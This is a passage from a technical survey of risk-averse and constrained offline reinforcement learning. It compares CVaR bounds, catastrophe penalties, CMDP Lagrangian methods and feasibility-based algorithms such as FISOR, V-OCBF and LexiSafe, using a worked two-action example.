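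### Lower confidence bounds on risk

If estimates of CVaR are unreliable, a learner can be pessimistic about them too. Wan and colleagues do this for single decisions. For each policy, they estimate the whole distribution of payoffs, reweighting the records to account for how often the data-collecting policy chose each action. If a policy would take an action that the data-collecting policy could not have chosen, one version assumes the lowest possible payoff. They then bound the error of the estimated distribution by R and subtract R × (range of payoffs)/α from the estimated CVaR. The learner chooses the policy with the highest result.

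The guarantee follows from the same argument as for expected return. With a stated probability over datasets, the learned policy's CVaR falls short of the best achievable CVaR by at most twice the best policy's penalty. As before, the data need to cover only the best policy well. The theorem requires that payoffs have known bounds and that the learner knows how likely the data-collecting policy was to choose each action it took.

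Wan and colleagues describe optimizing the worst outcomes as statistically no harder than optimizing the mean, but this ignores the factor 1/α. Suppose the dataset contains A and B equally often. At α = 0.5% and 95% confidence, their explicit bound needs about 560 million records before it guarantees a loss below 1, the largest loss possible in the example. The bound is very loose here. With only 20,000 records of B, counting catastrophes would lead the learner to the right choice about 99% of the time.

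Lowering α also reduces the limit on the catastrophe probability, p ≤ α(G − z)/D, by less than the formula suggests. When z comes from this guarantee, the allowance for limited data contains a factor of 1/α, which cancels the α in front. If a catastrophe accounts for most of the range of payoffs, that part of the limit is about 2R whatever α is, and only more data reduces it.

Wan and colleagues also argue that no method can achieve a better rate. For this argument, they assume that the best policy under a risk measure is at least as likely as any other policy to exceed any given payoff level. The two-action example violates this assumption because A is the better choice at α = 0.5%, yet B has the higher payoff 999 times out of 1,000. The guarantee for their own method does not depend on this assumption.

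Wang and colleagues extend pessimism about risk to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm for dynamic risk is pessimistic value iteration with the average over next states replaced by CVaR and a larger penalty. For runs of H steps, K recorded runs and S states, the loss is at most about

Σ (1 + (H − h)/α) √(C·S/K)

where the sum runs over the steps h, and C is the coverage coefficient of the policy that is best under the risk measure. For small α, keeping this bound fixed while reducing α from 5% to 0.5% takes roughly 100 times as many runs. The coverage condition may also be harder to meet than before, since operators who aim for a high average may seldom have acted as cautiously as the risk-averse policy would.

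It isn't clear how much of the 1/α factor is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues prove a general lower limit on the loss, but for CVaR that limit is zero whenever α is below 1 − 1/(2H), which is 95% for a run of ten steps. Offline learners can't collect new runs. For learners that can, *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a small α can require many runs on important states that are hard to reach.

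### What the offline algorithms achieved

Armengol Urpí and colleagues built the first fully offline risk-averse algorithm, O-RAAC. One network learns the distribution of returns instead of just its mean. A second imitates the actions in the data, and a third adjusts those actions slightly to increase the CVaR. In their tests, simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark incur random penalties for moving too fast or leaning too far.

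With half-cheetah data from a partly trained policy, O-RAAC averaged 214 on the worst tenth of runs and 331 overall. BEAR, a risk-neutral method that also stays close to the data, averaged 15 on the worst tenth and 312 overall. Without its imitation component, O-RAAC's average on the worst tenth fell to −55, so optimizing the worst outcomes alone did not protect it from errors where data were scarce.

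The half-cheetah's penalty is meant to represent a rare, catastrophic breakdown, but it occurs with probability 0.1 at each step above the speed threshold. A run with 50 such steps has a 99.5% chance of incurring it at least once. The test therefore involves frequent losses, which also lower the average return.

*Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) introduces CODAC, which extends conservative Q-learning from the mean return to the whole distribution of returns. CODAC applies a penalty that lowers every quantile of the predicted return (the 10% quantile, for example, is the return that the worst tenth of runs fall below) for actions that are rare in the data. For finite problems, Ma et al. prove that a large enough penalty puts every estimated quantile below its true value with high probability, so the same holds for CVaR at every α.

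The proof assumes that the probability density of returns never falls below some positive number ζ, and the penalty must grow as 1/ζ. B has only two possible payoffs, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption. Even if B's probability of 0.001 were spread evenly over payoffs from 0 to 0.9, the density there would be about 0.0011, and 1/ζ would be at least 900.

In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a simulated point robot can take a shortcut through a region that occasionally gives a large penalty. The training data came from an agent that ignored risk. CODAC trained on CVaR never entered the region, while CODAC trained on the mean spent 108 time steps there over 100 test runs, and conservative Q-learning spent 93. But the CVaR version also had the best average return, at −6.05 against −8.60 and −7.51. A risk-neutral learner with accurate estimates would therefore have chosen its policy too, so the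 other two methods failed here because they learned poorly, not because they optimized the average.

On data from a partly trained walking robot, the order was reversed. On the worst tenth of runs, conservative Q-learning scored 1,344, CODAC trained on the mean scored 1,159, and CODAC trained on CVaR scored 902. Ma and colleagues suggest that noisy CVaR estimates made training unstable.

Rigter and colleagues also tested both algorithms in the currency and HIV experiments described earlier. The table shows normalized scores on the worst tenth of runs for these two algorithms, 1R2R (the risk-averse method proposed in the same paper), and risk-neutral pessimistic methods. The last column averages the scores over 12 datasets from simulated robots subject to random pushes.

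| Method | Objective | Currency exchange | HIV treatment | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | CVaR | 64.0 | 53.9 | 36.9 |
| CODAC | CVaR | 67.6 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| O-RAAC | CVaR | 0.0 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | mean | 41.7 | 27.2 | 42.4 |
| RAMBO | mean | 28.7 | 52.5 | 29.1 |
| TD3+BC | mean | 27.0 | 35.8 | 41.2 |

Risk aversion clearly helps in currency exchange, where good average results and good worst-case results require different policies. On the robot datasets, conservative Q-learning beat 1R2R on six of the 12 and O-RAAC on all 12, probably because a fall lowers both the average and the tail, so a method that prevents falls well does well on either measure. Tuning for the worst tenth of outcomes may also have helped the risk-neutral methods.

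With α = 10%, the level in all these experiments, even a perfect CVaR optimizer would choose B.

### One mechanism or two?

O-RAAC and CODAC handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using imitation or a penalty for thin data and CVaR for chance. 1R2R, by Rigter and colleagues, handles both with a single mechanism. It trains an ensemble of environment models on the data. To simulate a step, it draws a set of possible next states from the ensemble, uses the duality to make the worst of them more likely, and trains the policy on the result. The possible next states vary widely if the environment is random or if the models' predictions differ, so the policy learns to avoid both situations.

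If both kinds of uncertainty follow a normal distribution, α = 10% lowers the estimated value of the next state by

1.75 × √(σ_E² + σ_A²)

where σ_E is the standard deviation due to disagreement between models and σ_A the standard deviation due to chance, both in units of value. As data accumulate, σ_E shrinks but σ_A does not, so this penalty does not vanish as an ordinary pessimistic penalty does.

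Experiments with 1R2R give some support to optimizing the worst outcomes. In currency exchange, a version with a single model, whose risk aversion can respond only to randomness in the task, scored 61.3 on the worst tenth of outcomes, about twice the score of an ensemble without risk aversion. In robot tasks without randomness, removing the risk aversion made training diverge on several datasets, which suggests that it had protected the policy from model errors.

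A designer may want to treat uncertainty from limited data (σ_E) differently from uncertainty due to chance (σ_A). A combined penalty is the same for an action with σ_E = 4 and σ_A = 3 as for one with σ_E = 0 and σ_A = 5, although more data could reduce only the first action's penalty. Rigter and colleagues themselves suggest separate settings as future work, particularly for cases where the estimate of one kind of uncertainty is unreliable. Caution about chance is also unnecessary when only the average matters. In a scheduling task, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) replaced a penalty on the mean with CODAC's penalty on the whole distribution, and average performance became slightly worse.

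A single mechanism also depends on models that can represent the rare event. Each model in 1R2R's ensemble predicts a normal distribution, which Rigter and colleagues warn is unsuitable when outcomes form separate clusters, as B's do. A normal distribution with B's mean and standard deviation has a CVaR of 0.908 at α = 0.5%, so a planner using it would choose B, although the true CVaR is 0.8. Armengol Urpí and colleagues observed this kind of error in a simulated car that risks a penalty whenever it exceeds a speed limit. A competing method that assumed normally distributed returns underestimated the risk and drove as fast as possible, averaging 15.8 on the worst tenth of runs. Their own method learned the full distribution and kept to the limit. They omitted its imitation component because this test was not offline. It averaged 48.0 on the worst tenth of runs, but also only 48.0 overall,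 compared with 79.8 overall for the competing method.

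## Is a large enough penalty for catastrophe sufficient?

Risk measures such as CVaR change how an agent summarizes its returns. A simpler remedy is to keep maximizing the average return but change the reward, subtracting a penalty for catastrophe large enough that the safe action has the highest average.

In the two-action example, suppose a catastrophe pays −r instead of 0. B then averages 0.999 − 0.001r, which falls below A's 0.9 once r exceeds 99. For a general catastrophe probability q, A is better if

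r > 0.1/q − 1

If q is one in a million, the penalty has to be almost 100,000. The required penalty also depends on B's advantage over A when nothing goes wrong, which is 0.1 here. If A's reward were only 0.5, a penalty of 99 would no longer be enough at q = 0.001, and the designer would need more than 499.

The formula gives a finite answer for every q above zero, so a large enough penalty is sufficient here for an agent that knows the probabilities. The problem is harder for an agent that has to learn them from experience.

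### What a large penalty does to learning

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car that learns to overtake. A run with an accident returns −r. Every other run returns between −1 and 1, with high values for smooth overtaking and low values for staying stuck in lane. Accidents with probability p contribute −pr to the expected return, so when pr is small, the learner may prefer a reckless policy that completes more manoeuvres. To keep the probability of an accident below p, the designer must therefore make r much larger than 1/p. The exact multiple depends on how much more the reckless policy returns when it avoids an accident. In the worst case, the accident-free policy always returns −1 and the reckless one returns 1 whenever it avoids an accident, so r must exceed about 2/p.

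Their lemma shows what this does to the variance of the return R. Accidents alone make the average of R² at least pr², while the average of R is at most pr + (1 − p) away from zero. The variance is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R, so

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

For small p and r of at least 1/p, the right side is close to pr².

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target accident probability of p = 10⁻⁹. If the penalty r is ten billion, which is ten times 1/p, accidents at that rate lower the expected return by 10, and the variance of the return is about 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹. Without accidents, the variance would be at most 1. Estimating the expected return with a standard error of 1 would take about a hundred billion runs.

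A learner would also need a billion runs, on average, to encounter one accident. The manoeuvre in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' demonstration, in which cars merge from both sides of the road, lasts about 25 seconds, so a billion attempts would take one car nearly 800 years.

The two-action example scales in the same way:

| B's catastrophe probability | Penalty at which A and B tie | Variance of B's payoff at that penalty | Average number of uses per catastrophe |
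|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99,999 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99,999,999 | 10 million | 1 billion |

A smaller penalty r would not make accidents easier to learn about. If each run has a small probability p of an accident, the relative error in the estimated expected penalty from accidents after n runs is about 1/√(np), whatever the value of r. Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 accidents, and so about 100/p runs. However, a large r does add noise to the estimate of everything else, such as which way of overtaking is smoother.

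This is a particular problem for policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy after each batch of runs in the direction that seems to raise the return. Suppose p is one in a million, r is ten million and each batch has 1,000 runs. About 999 batches in 1,000 contain no accident, and updates from these batches make the driving bolder if bolder driving completes more manoeuvres. In the remaining batch, one accident lowers the average return by 10,000 and outweighs every other signal. The usual way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline from the return, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They instead put safety into hard constraints outside the learned part of the system.

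### A threshold that guarantees safety

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) proves that a finite penalty is enough, under assumptions that rule out much of this difficulty. It assumes that the environment is deterministic and that an engineer has listed the unsafe states. Some other states are irrecoverable, because every sequence of actions from them ends in an unsafe state. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop is in such a state before it hits anyone. The key assumption is that once an action leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state, failure follows within H* steps.

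Unsafe states are absorbing, and the agent receives −C at every step after entering one. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After a fatal action, the agent can collect at most r_max for H* steps and then gets −C for ever, so its discounted return is at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H\*) − Cγ^H\*] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

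r_max(1 − γ^H\*) − Cγ^H\* < r_min

and solving for C gives the threshold

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H\* − r_max

Above this value, an optimal policy that starts in a safe state never takes a fatal action. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is as follows:

| Steps until failure (H*) | Minimum C, rewards from 0 to 1 | Minimum C, rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 2.73 |
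| 500 | 151 | 152 |
| 1,000 | 23,163 | 23,164 |

The threshold depends on the delay between the fatal action and the failure, because discounting shrinks the penalty over that delay. It does not depend on how late in the run the fatal action comes. The formula also contains no probability, because a fatal action in a deterministic world always leads to failure. This is why C can be as low as 0.11, whereas the two-action example needs a penalty of 99.

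The result does not carry over easily to random outcomes. An appendix to the paper sketches a version in which the agent should avoid actions whose risk is at least p. This version requires qγ^H > p, where q is a lower limit on the chance that such an action leads to failure within H steps. But q cannot exceed p under the paper's definitions, so the condition never holds. A more basic obstacle is that if one action has a risk just below p and another just above it, their expected penalties are nearly equal, and a small difference in ordinary reward can determine which one the agent chooses.

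Thomas and colleagues do allow for an imperfect model of a deterministic environment. Their planner considers a set of possible next states and assumes the worst one, like the worst-outcome rule described earlier. If the set always contains the true next state and some action's value under this assumption is at least r_min/(1 − γ), the planner chooses a safe action. Their practical algorithm averages over models instead, because assuming the worst made it too cautious and hampered exploration. On four simulated robots, its returns were similar to or better than those of methods that learn without a model, and it had a fraction of their safety violations. A larger penalty C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

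*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a single penalty at the moment of failure. The proof again assumes deterministic dynamics, discounting and a limit on the time from the point of no return to failure. For any penalty above a finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and achieves as much return as the best safe policy.

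The minimum penalty can still be very large. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot drives along a shelf, losing reward until it reaches the far end, but it gains reward while falling off. If discounting reduces a reward by a factor of e per unit of time, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 for a fall that lasts one unit, 295 for five units and 43,900 for ten. They therefore advise penalizing the earliest state from which failure is inevitable. A car, for example, would be penalized when it can no longer stop in time, before it collides.

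### When failing early pays

Many simulators end the run when the agent fails, which is equivalent to entering an absorbing state where every reward is 0. If ordinary rewards are positive, an agent that fails therefore loses the reward it would have received later. The hopper in the offline experiments described earlier gets a point per step for staying upright. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from their version so that the reward would not already encode safety.

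If ordinary rewards are negative, the agent can avoid them by ending the run. For example, if every step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, continuing forever has a return of −100, while failing immediately with a single penalty of 50 has a return of −50. The optimal policy therefore fails immediately. A single penalty would have to exceed 100 to prevent this, or 1,000 with a discount factor of 0.999. A permanent penalty of C per step is a simpler solution. When failure is immediate, any C above 1 is enough at every discount factor, because the agent compares −C with −1 over the same future steps. When failure is delayed, C must also make up for the discounting during the delay, as in the table above.

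Negative rewards raise the penalty needed to make the optimal policy safe, even when they serve a sensible purpose. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching a stable orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When the reward instead discouraged high speed and use of the thruster, including in recoverable states, the penalty had to reach 136. Rewarding the satellite for being at roughly the right distance, regardless of its speed, raised the required penalty to 111, because a satellite already bound to crash could still collect that reward.

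Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, illustrate early failure with a short chain of states in which each step costs 1. The goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away, so without an extra penalty the best policy enters the unsafe state. Their general result covers tasks with random outcomes and no discounting, in which every run ends at a goal or in an unsafe state. A policy counts as safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of failure, which need not be close to zero. A sufficient penalty is

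(largest reward − smallest reward) × D/Δ

where D is the longest expected duration of a run, over all starting states and all policies certain to finish, and Δ measures how much policies differ in their probability of failure. Taken literally, their definition makes Δ zero as soon as two different policies are equally safe, so the formula is useful only if Δ is the smallest difference between policies that do differ in risk.

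In the two-action example, rewards range from 0 to 1, D is 1 and Δ is 0.001, so the formula gives a penalty of 1,000. Any penalty above 99 works here, so the formula gives a sufficient penalty, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as the exact threshold. The formula does show that the penalty must again grow in proportion to 1/p when the outcome is random and A is completely safe.

Because D and Δ are hard to estimate, the practical version of the method sets the penalty to the difference between the agent's highest and lowest value estimates. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule. On a simulated navigation task, the 2023 version had far fewer collisions than methods that impose a limit on cost, though its returns were lower. But the rule effectively sets Δ to 1, which is too high for rare random failures. In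 the two-action example, all values lie between 0 and 1, so the learned penalty would stay near 1 and the agent would keep choosing B.

### Optimal policies and learned policies

The threshold results and the variance lemma are consistent, because the thresholds describe which policy is optimal for a given reward function, while the lemma describes how hard it is to find that policy from sampled runs. With a penalty of 200 in the two-action example, B's true average is about 0.8 and A is optimal. But a learner whose records of B contain no catastrophe still estimates B's average as 1, however large the penalty. A larger penalty also loosens a Hoeffding lower confidence bound.

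Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that any algorithm for maximizing expected return needs at least 1/p runs. This holds for a learner that can learn about accidents only by having them. An engineer who knows that collisions are unsafe and has a good model of braking can let the agent plan to avoid a collision that has never occurred, as Thomas and colleagues do. A designer can also build the penalty into the agent's prior beliefs, as Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) do in *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents*, so that the agent is wary of novel schemes that could plausibly lead to a very negative reward. In both cases, the protection comes from knowledge that the penalty itself does not supply.

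Massiani and colleagues leave random disturbances and neural networks as open problems. Their proof relies on the penalty lowering the values of doomed states without changing the values of safe states. A neural network estimates both sets of values with the same parameters, so a large penalty can also distort its estimates for safe states.

### A price for catastrophe

With any finite penalty, enough ordinary reward can outweigh a catastrophe, even for an agent with perfect knowledge. If the penalty is one million, B's advantage of 0.1 justifies a catastrophe probability of up to about 1 in 10 million per use. At that probability, 10 million uses of B would earn an extra million points, just enough to offset the expected penalty, and carry a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. But a catastrophe is by definition an outcome that no later reward makes acceptable, so on this view no finite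 penalty is large enough.

An infinite penalty is consistent with the definition but makes all actions with any risk of catastrophe equally bad, as the worst-outcome rule does. The agent could rank actions by catastrophe probability first and use reward only to break ties, but then the smallest difference in risk would outweigh any benefit.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* defends a requirement that catastrophe have zero probability, which it describes as the limiting case of an infinite penalty or a zero budget for failures. It assumes that there is a set of states in which the agent can remain safe with certainty, and that a filter can replace every action that would leave this set. Disturbances may be unknown, but they must stay within stated limits. Where these assumptions hold, the agent can maximize reward among completely safe policies without anyone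 having to choose a penalty for catastrophe.

A defender of finite penalties can reply that, in medicine or on public roads, every feasible policy carries some risk. A doctor who refused every treatment that might kill would let patients die of their illnesses. Suppose doing nothing has a reward of 0 and a catastrophe probability of 1 in a billion, while a useful action has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 2 in a billion. A penalty above 900 million makes doing nothing the better choice. Anyone who would still choose the useful action is trading extra risk for reward at some rate, whether or not that rate appears in a reward function. Where no policy can avoid failure with certainty, Massiani and colleagues also recommend a limit on risk, and they expect penalties to make the resulting policies worse.

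The reply shows that some trade-off between reward and risk is unavoidable, but not that the penalty should be fixed. With a fixed penalty, the agent accepts more risk when more reward is on offer. If the penalty is one million, a gain of 0.1 justifies a risk of 1 in 10 million, and a gain of 1,000 justifies a risk of about 1 in 1,000. A fixed penalty therefore limits the risk only if the designer can also limit what the agent could gain by taking it.

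A penalty also cannot reliably produce a chosen level of risk. Suppose the designer in the two-action example will accept half of B's risk, or 1 catastrophe in 2,000 uses on average. The best policy within that limit chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin. But the optimal policy under a penalty always chooses B if the penalty is below 99 and always chooses A if it is above 99. At exactly 99, the coin toss is optimal, but so is every other mixture, including always choosing B.

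## What changes when safety is a constraint instead of part of the reward?

With a penalty, the agent in the two-action example accepts either all of B's risk or none of it, and switches at a penalty of 99. A designer who wants a particular level of risk can state it as a constraint. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which every step has a cost c as well as a reward. The agent solves

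max over π of J(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ

where J_c(π) is the expected sum of costs, usually discounted, and κ is the limit.

Suppose a catastrophe costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the designer allows a catastrophe probability of 1 in 10,000 per decision. A policy that chooses B with probability x has a catastrophe probability of 0.001x, so x can be at most 0.1. Its expected payoff is 0.9 + 0.099x, which rises with x. The best policy therefore chooses B 10% of the time and earns 0.9099 per decision.

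This policy uses its whole risk allowance to gain about 1% over always choosing A. The designer should therefore expect the actual catastrophe rate to equal the limit. At that rate, at least one catastrophe in 10,000 decisions is more likely than not.

### The Lagrangian

Most algorithms turn the constraint into an adjustable penalty. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − κ)

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a price per unit of cost. The learner looks for the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier that minimizes it. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises, and while the policy stays below the limit, λ falls towards zero. For the two-action example,

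L = 0.9 + 0.099x − λ(0.001x − 0.0001)

At λ = 99, the terms in x cancel, so L is 0.9099 for every x. The right multiplier is therefore the penalty at which A and B tie, and the constraint then determines how often to use B. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) note that the Lagrangian and constrained problems have the same solution if some policy is strictly below the limit and the learner can draw its policy at random from a distribution.

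Finding that solution is harder because the best response switches from always B to always A as the multiplier λ rises past 99, so a learner that adjusts the policy and λ together can swing between the two. Chemingui and colleagues report that Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate, diverge or become so cautious that they get almost no reward. Their method chooses λ from a few fixed values and learns how often to use each. Two values were enough for good results on the benchmark they used.

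In their formulation, the expected-cost limit applies to the average over the random choice of policy. A designer could therefore satisfy it by deploying "always B" with probability 10% and "always A" otherwise, even though "always B" alone exceeds the limit tenfold.

### What the limit applies to

A CMDP limits an average. Other formulations limit the probability of catastrophe over a whole period of use, or require every state the agent can reach to be safe.

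| Limit on | Condition | What it allows in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per decision | at most 0.0001 | B 10% of the time |
| Catastrophe probability over 1,000 decisions | at most 1% | B about 1% of the time |
| Every reachable state | no catastrophe possible | A only |

Expected cost equals the probability of catastrophe when a run can incur the cost only once, the cost is 1, and there is no discounting. If a run can contain several violations, their expected number is an upper bound on the probability of at least one. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 per run therefore keeps that probability at or below 1%, but a limit of 10 does not restrict it. Discounting weakens the link further because late catastrophes then add little to the cost.

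*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), which introduces the FISOR algorithm, calls a ban on violations in any state a hard constraint, as opposed to a soft one. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that limits on expected cost leave unsafe states too likely for road vehicles. It keeps such a limit but adds a network that checks whether the next several states of a trajectory are all safe.

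Averaging causes a similar problem in language models. Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a chatbot to maximize a learned helpfulness score while keeping the average of a learned harm score across prompts below a limit. Harmless answers get negative harm scores, so four answers scoring −1 offset one scoring +4. In 2024, Peng and colleagues named this effect safety compensation. Their correction, Rectified Policy Optimization, penalizes violations on each prompt separately, so a safe answer to one prompt no longer offsets an unsafe answer to another.

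### Pessimism about cost

An agent whose estimated risk is already at the limit has no margin for error. If B's true catastrophe rate is twice the estimate, the agent's risk is twice the limit. The learner also tends to select policies whose risks it has underestimated, just as an ordinary offline learner tends to select actions whose returns it has overestimated.

The remedy is to apply pessimism in the opposite direction. The learner computes an upper bound U(π) that exceeds the true expected cost with, say, 95% confidence for all policies at once. Among the policies with U(π) ≤ κ, it selects the one with the highest lower bound on return. If the bounds hold, the selected policy π̂ satisfies

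J_c(π̂) ≤ U(π̂) ≤ κ

Suppose the learner knows that A is safe but has to estimate B's catastrophe rate from records. In the table, the limit of 1 in 10,000 per decision applies to a 95% upper bound on that rate.

| Records of B | Upper limit on B's rate | Share of decisions for B | True risk per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, no catastrophe | 0.60% | 1.7% | 0.17 |
| 10,000, 10 catastrophes | 0.17% | 5.9% | 0.59 |
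| 1 million, 1,000 catastrophes | 0.105% | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| unlimited | 0.1% | 10% | 1 |

With the same records, the LCB rule would use B every time. Pessimism about cost comes closer to avoiding catastrophe because missing data count as possible danger, and no amount of extra reward can offset that danger. As data accumulate, the uncertainty margin shrinks and the agent moves towards the designer's limit, whereas an agent using an LCB on return moves towards the unconstrained policy. The protection still depends on someone having defined the cost correctly, and with enough data the agent will incur as much cost as the limit allows.

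Amani and Yang, in *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization*, give an algorithm of this kind for sequences of decisions. It first builds a conservative set of policies that the data show to be safe, then chooses pessimistically within that set. Their upper bound on the loss of return nearly matches the best bounds for offline learning without a safety requirement, apart from an extra factor that depends on the constraint. The safety requirement applies to the expected cost, despite the words "strictly safe" in the title.

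*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses the idea for agents that learn by trial and error. A network called the safety critic is trained to overestimate each action's probability of failure, and the agent avoids actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold. The paper proves that the probability of failure stays bounded throughout training. In the experiments, the agent still failed sometimes, even with the threshold at zero. The paper attributes this mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which the theory does not fully cover.

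### Offline methods that limit average cost

*COptiDICE* (2022) adds a cost constraint to an earlier method, OptiDICE, which optimizes how often the agent visits each state and action instead of optimizing the policy directly. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the OptiDICE problem as

max over d of Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − α Σ μ(s, a) f(d(s, a)/μ(s, a))

As in the coverage coefficient, d(s, a) is the new policy's share of time on a state-action pair, and μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the data. The function f penalizes ratios far from 1, which keeps the policy close to the data. Another condition limits d to visit frequencies that some policy could produce in the environment.

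In these terms the expected cost is Σ d(s, a) c(s, a), and COptiDICE keeps an upper estimate of it below the limit. The learner estimates the ratio d/μ for each recorded pair. If the records in the two-action example are split evenly between A and B, and α is close to zero, the solution under the limit of 1 in 10,000 has ratios of 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. CPQ trains a generative model of the recorded actions to recognize unfamiliar ones, and raises their estimated costs. The paper proves that, with a suitable setting, these estimates are above the cost limit. When CPQ updates its reward estimates, it gives no credit for future actions whose estimated cost is too high. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) note in *V-OCBF* that assigning such large costs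 can distort the value estimates and make the policy generalize worse.

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several offline methods on 12 simulated robot tasks. The table summarizes the results. A cost of 1 means a policy's average cost equals the limit, and the benchmark counts any policy with a cost below 1 as safe.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average cost | Average reward |
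|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 4 of 12 | 2.45 | 0.52 |
| CPQ | 7 of 12 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Imitation of the safe runs only | 9 of 12 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| FISOR | 12 of 12 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| LexiSafe | 12 of 12 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

COptiDICE and CPQ aim to meet the limit, but they met it less often than plain imitation of the safe runs did. Yang and colleagues blame COptiDICE's results on inaccurate estimates of the ratios. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced LexiSafe, but FISOR's much lower safety costs fit its aim of avoiding every violation.

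### Methods that try to keep every state safe

FISOR and related methods first estimate from which states the agent can still avoid all future violations. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, describe the approach, which they also adopt. A function h is positive in states that violate the constraint and negative or zero elsewhere. The hazard of a state is

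V_h(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t)

or the worst value of h on the best available path. A state is feasible if its hazard is at most 0. The infeasible states include the irrecoverable ones described earlier.

The learner trains the policy to raise the return in feasible states and to reduce the violation in infeasible ones. Each recorded transition serves only one of these aims, so the method needs no multiplier to balance reward against cost. Keswani and colleagues also estimate both hazard and reward pessimistically. They train two networks for each, and use the higher hazard estimate and the lower reward estimate. They report that their method met the cost limits on every task they tested.

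The definition suits deterministic environments. When outcomes are random, the training procedure can classify a dangerous action as feasible. Following FISOR, Keswani and colleagues set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in violating ones, and they fit the hazard of each action by least squares, which averages over the possible next states. Ignoring discounting, B's estimated hazard is

0.999 × (−1) + 0.001 × 25 = −0.974

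This is below 0, so B counts as feasible, and training then favours B because it gives more reward. An action's estimated hazard becomes positive only if it causes a catastrophe in more than 1 in 26 uses. The second network doesn't help, since both learn the same average. To reject actions with a risk above 1 in 10,000, the designer would have to raise the value of 25 to 9,999, which brings back the problem of choosing a large enough penalty. So although the definition rules out B completely, the learned version could use B every time, with ten times the risk of the policy under the average-cost limit.

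V-OCBF, the method of Tayal and colleagues, learns a similar function and uses it as a filter on another policy's actions. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, that is negative in failure states. The method learns a barrier function W that should satisfy

W(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of W(s′) }

where s′ is the next state. States with W(s) ≥ 0 are those from which the agent can stay safe. In practice, the method learns only from recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to safer states. When the agent runs, the filter takes the action that a reference policy proposes and changes it as little as possible, subject to a limit on how fast W may fall. This step requires a model of the dynamics, which the method also learns from the data.

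Tayal and colleagues prove that an agent that starts in the safe set will still be in it one step later if the barrier and the dynamics are exact. In a test where a simulated vehicle had to avoid an obstacle, 98.3% of V-OCBF's episodes were safe, compared with 95.8% for FISOR, 68.9% for COptiDICE and 48.9% for imitation. At V-OCBF's rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 episodes is still about 82%. When the filter used the true dynamics, 99.5% of V-OCBF's episodes were safe. Weighting the safer outcomes more heavily also makes the method optimistic about chance events, and Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that its safety has to be tested empirically because of function approximation and errors in the learned dynamics.

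### Safety first, then reward

LexiSafe gives safety priority over reward. It keeps its policy close to the one that produced the data, and its training alternates between two phases. The first reduces the expected cost, and the second raises the return among policies whose expected cost is at most κ. A policy that strictly put safety first would always choose A, which has the lower cost. LexiSafe's second phase allows any expected cost up to κ, so its ideal policy in the example again chooses B 10% of the time. This may explain why its average cost in the comparison was about nine times FISOR's.

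Yang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost of the policy from the first phase exceeds κ by at most a constant times

c_max √(C(mD log m + log(1/ξ))) / ((1 − γ)² √n)

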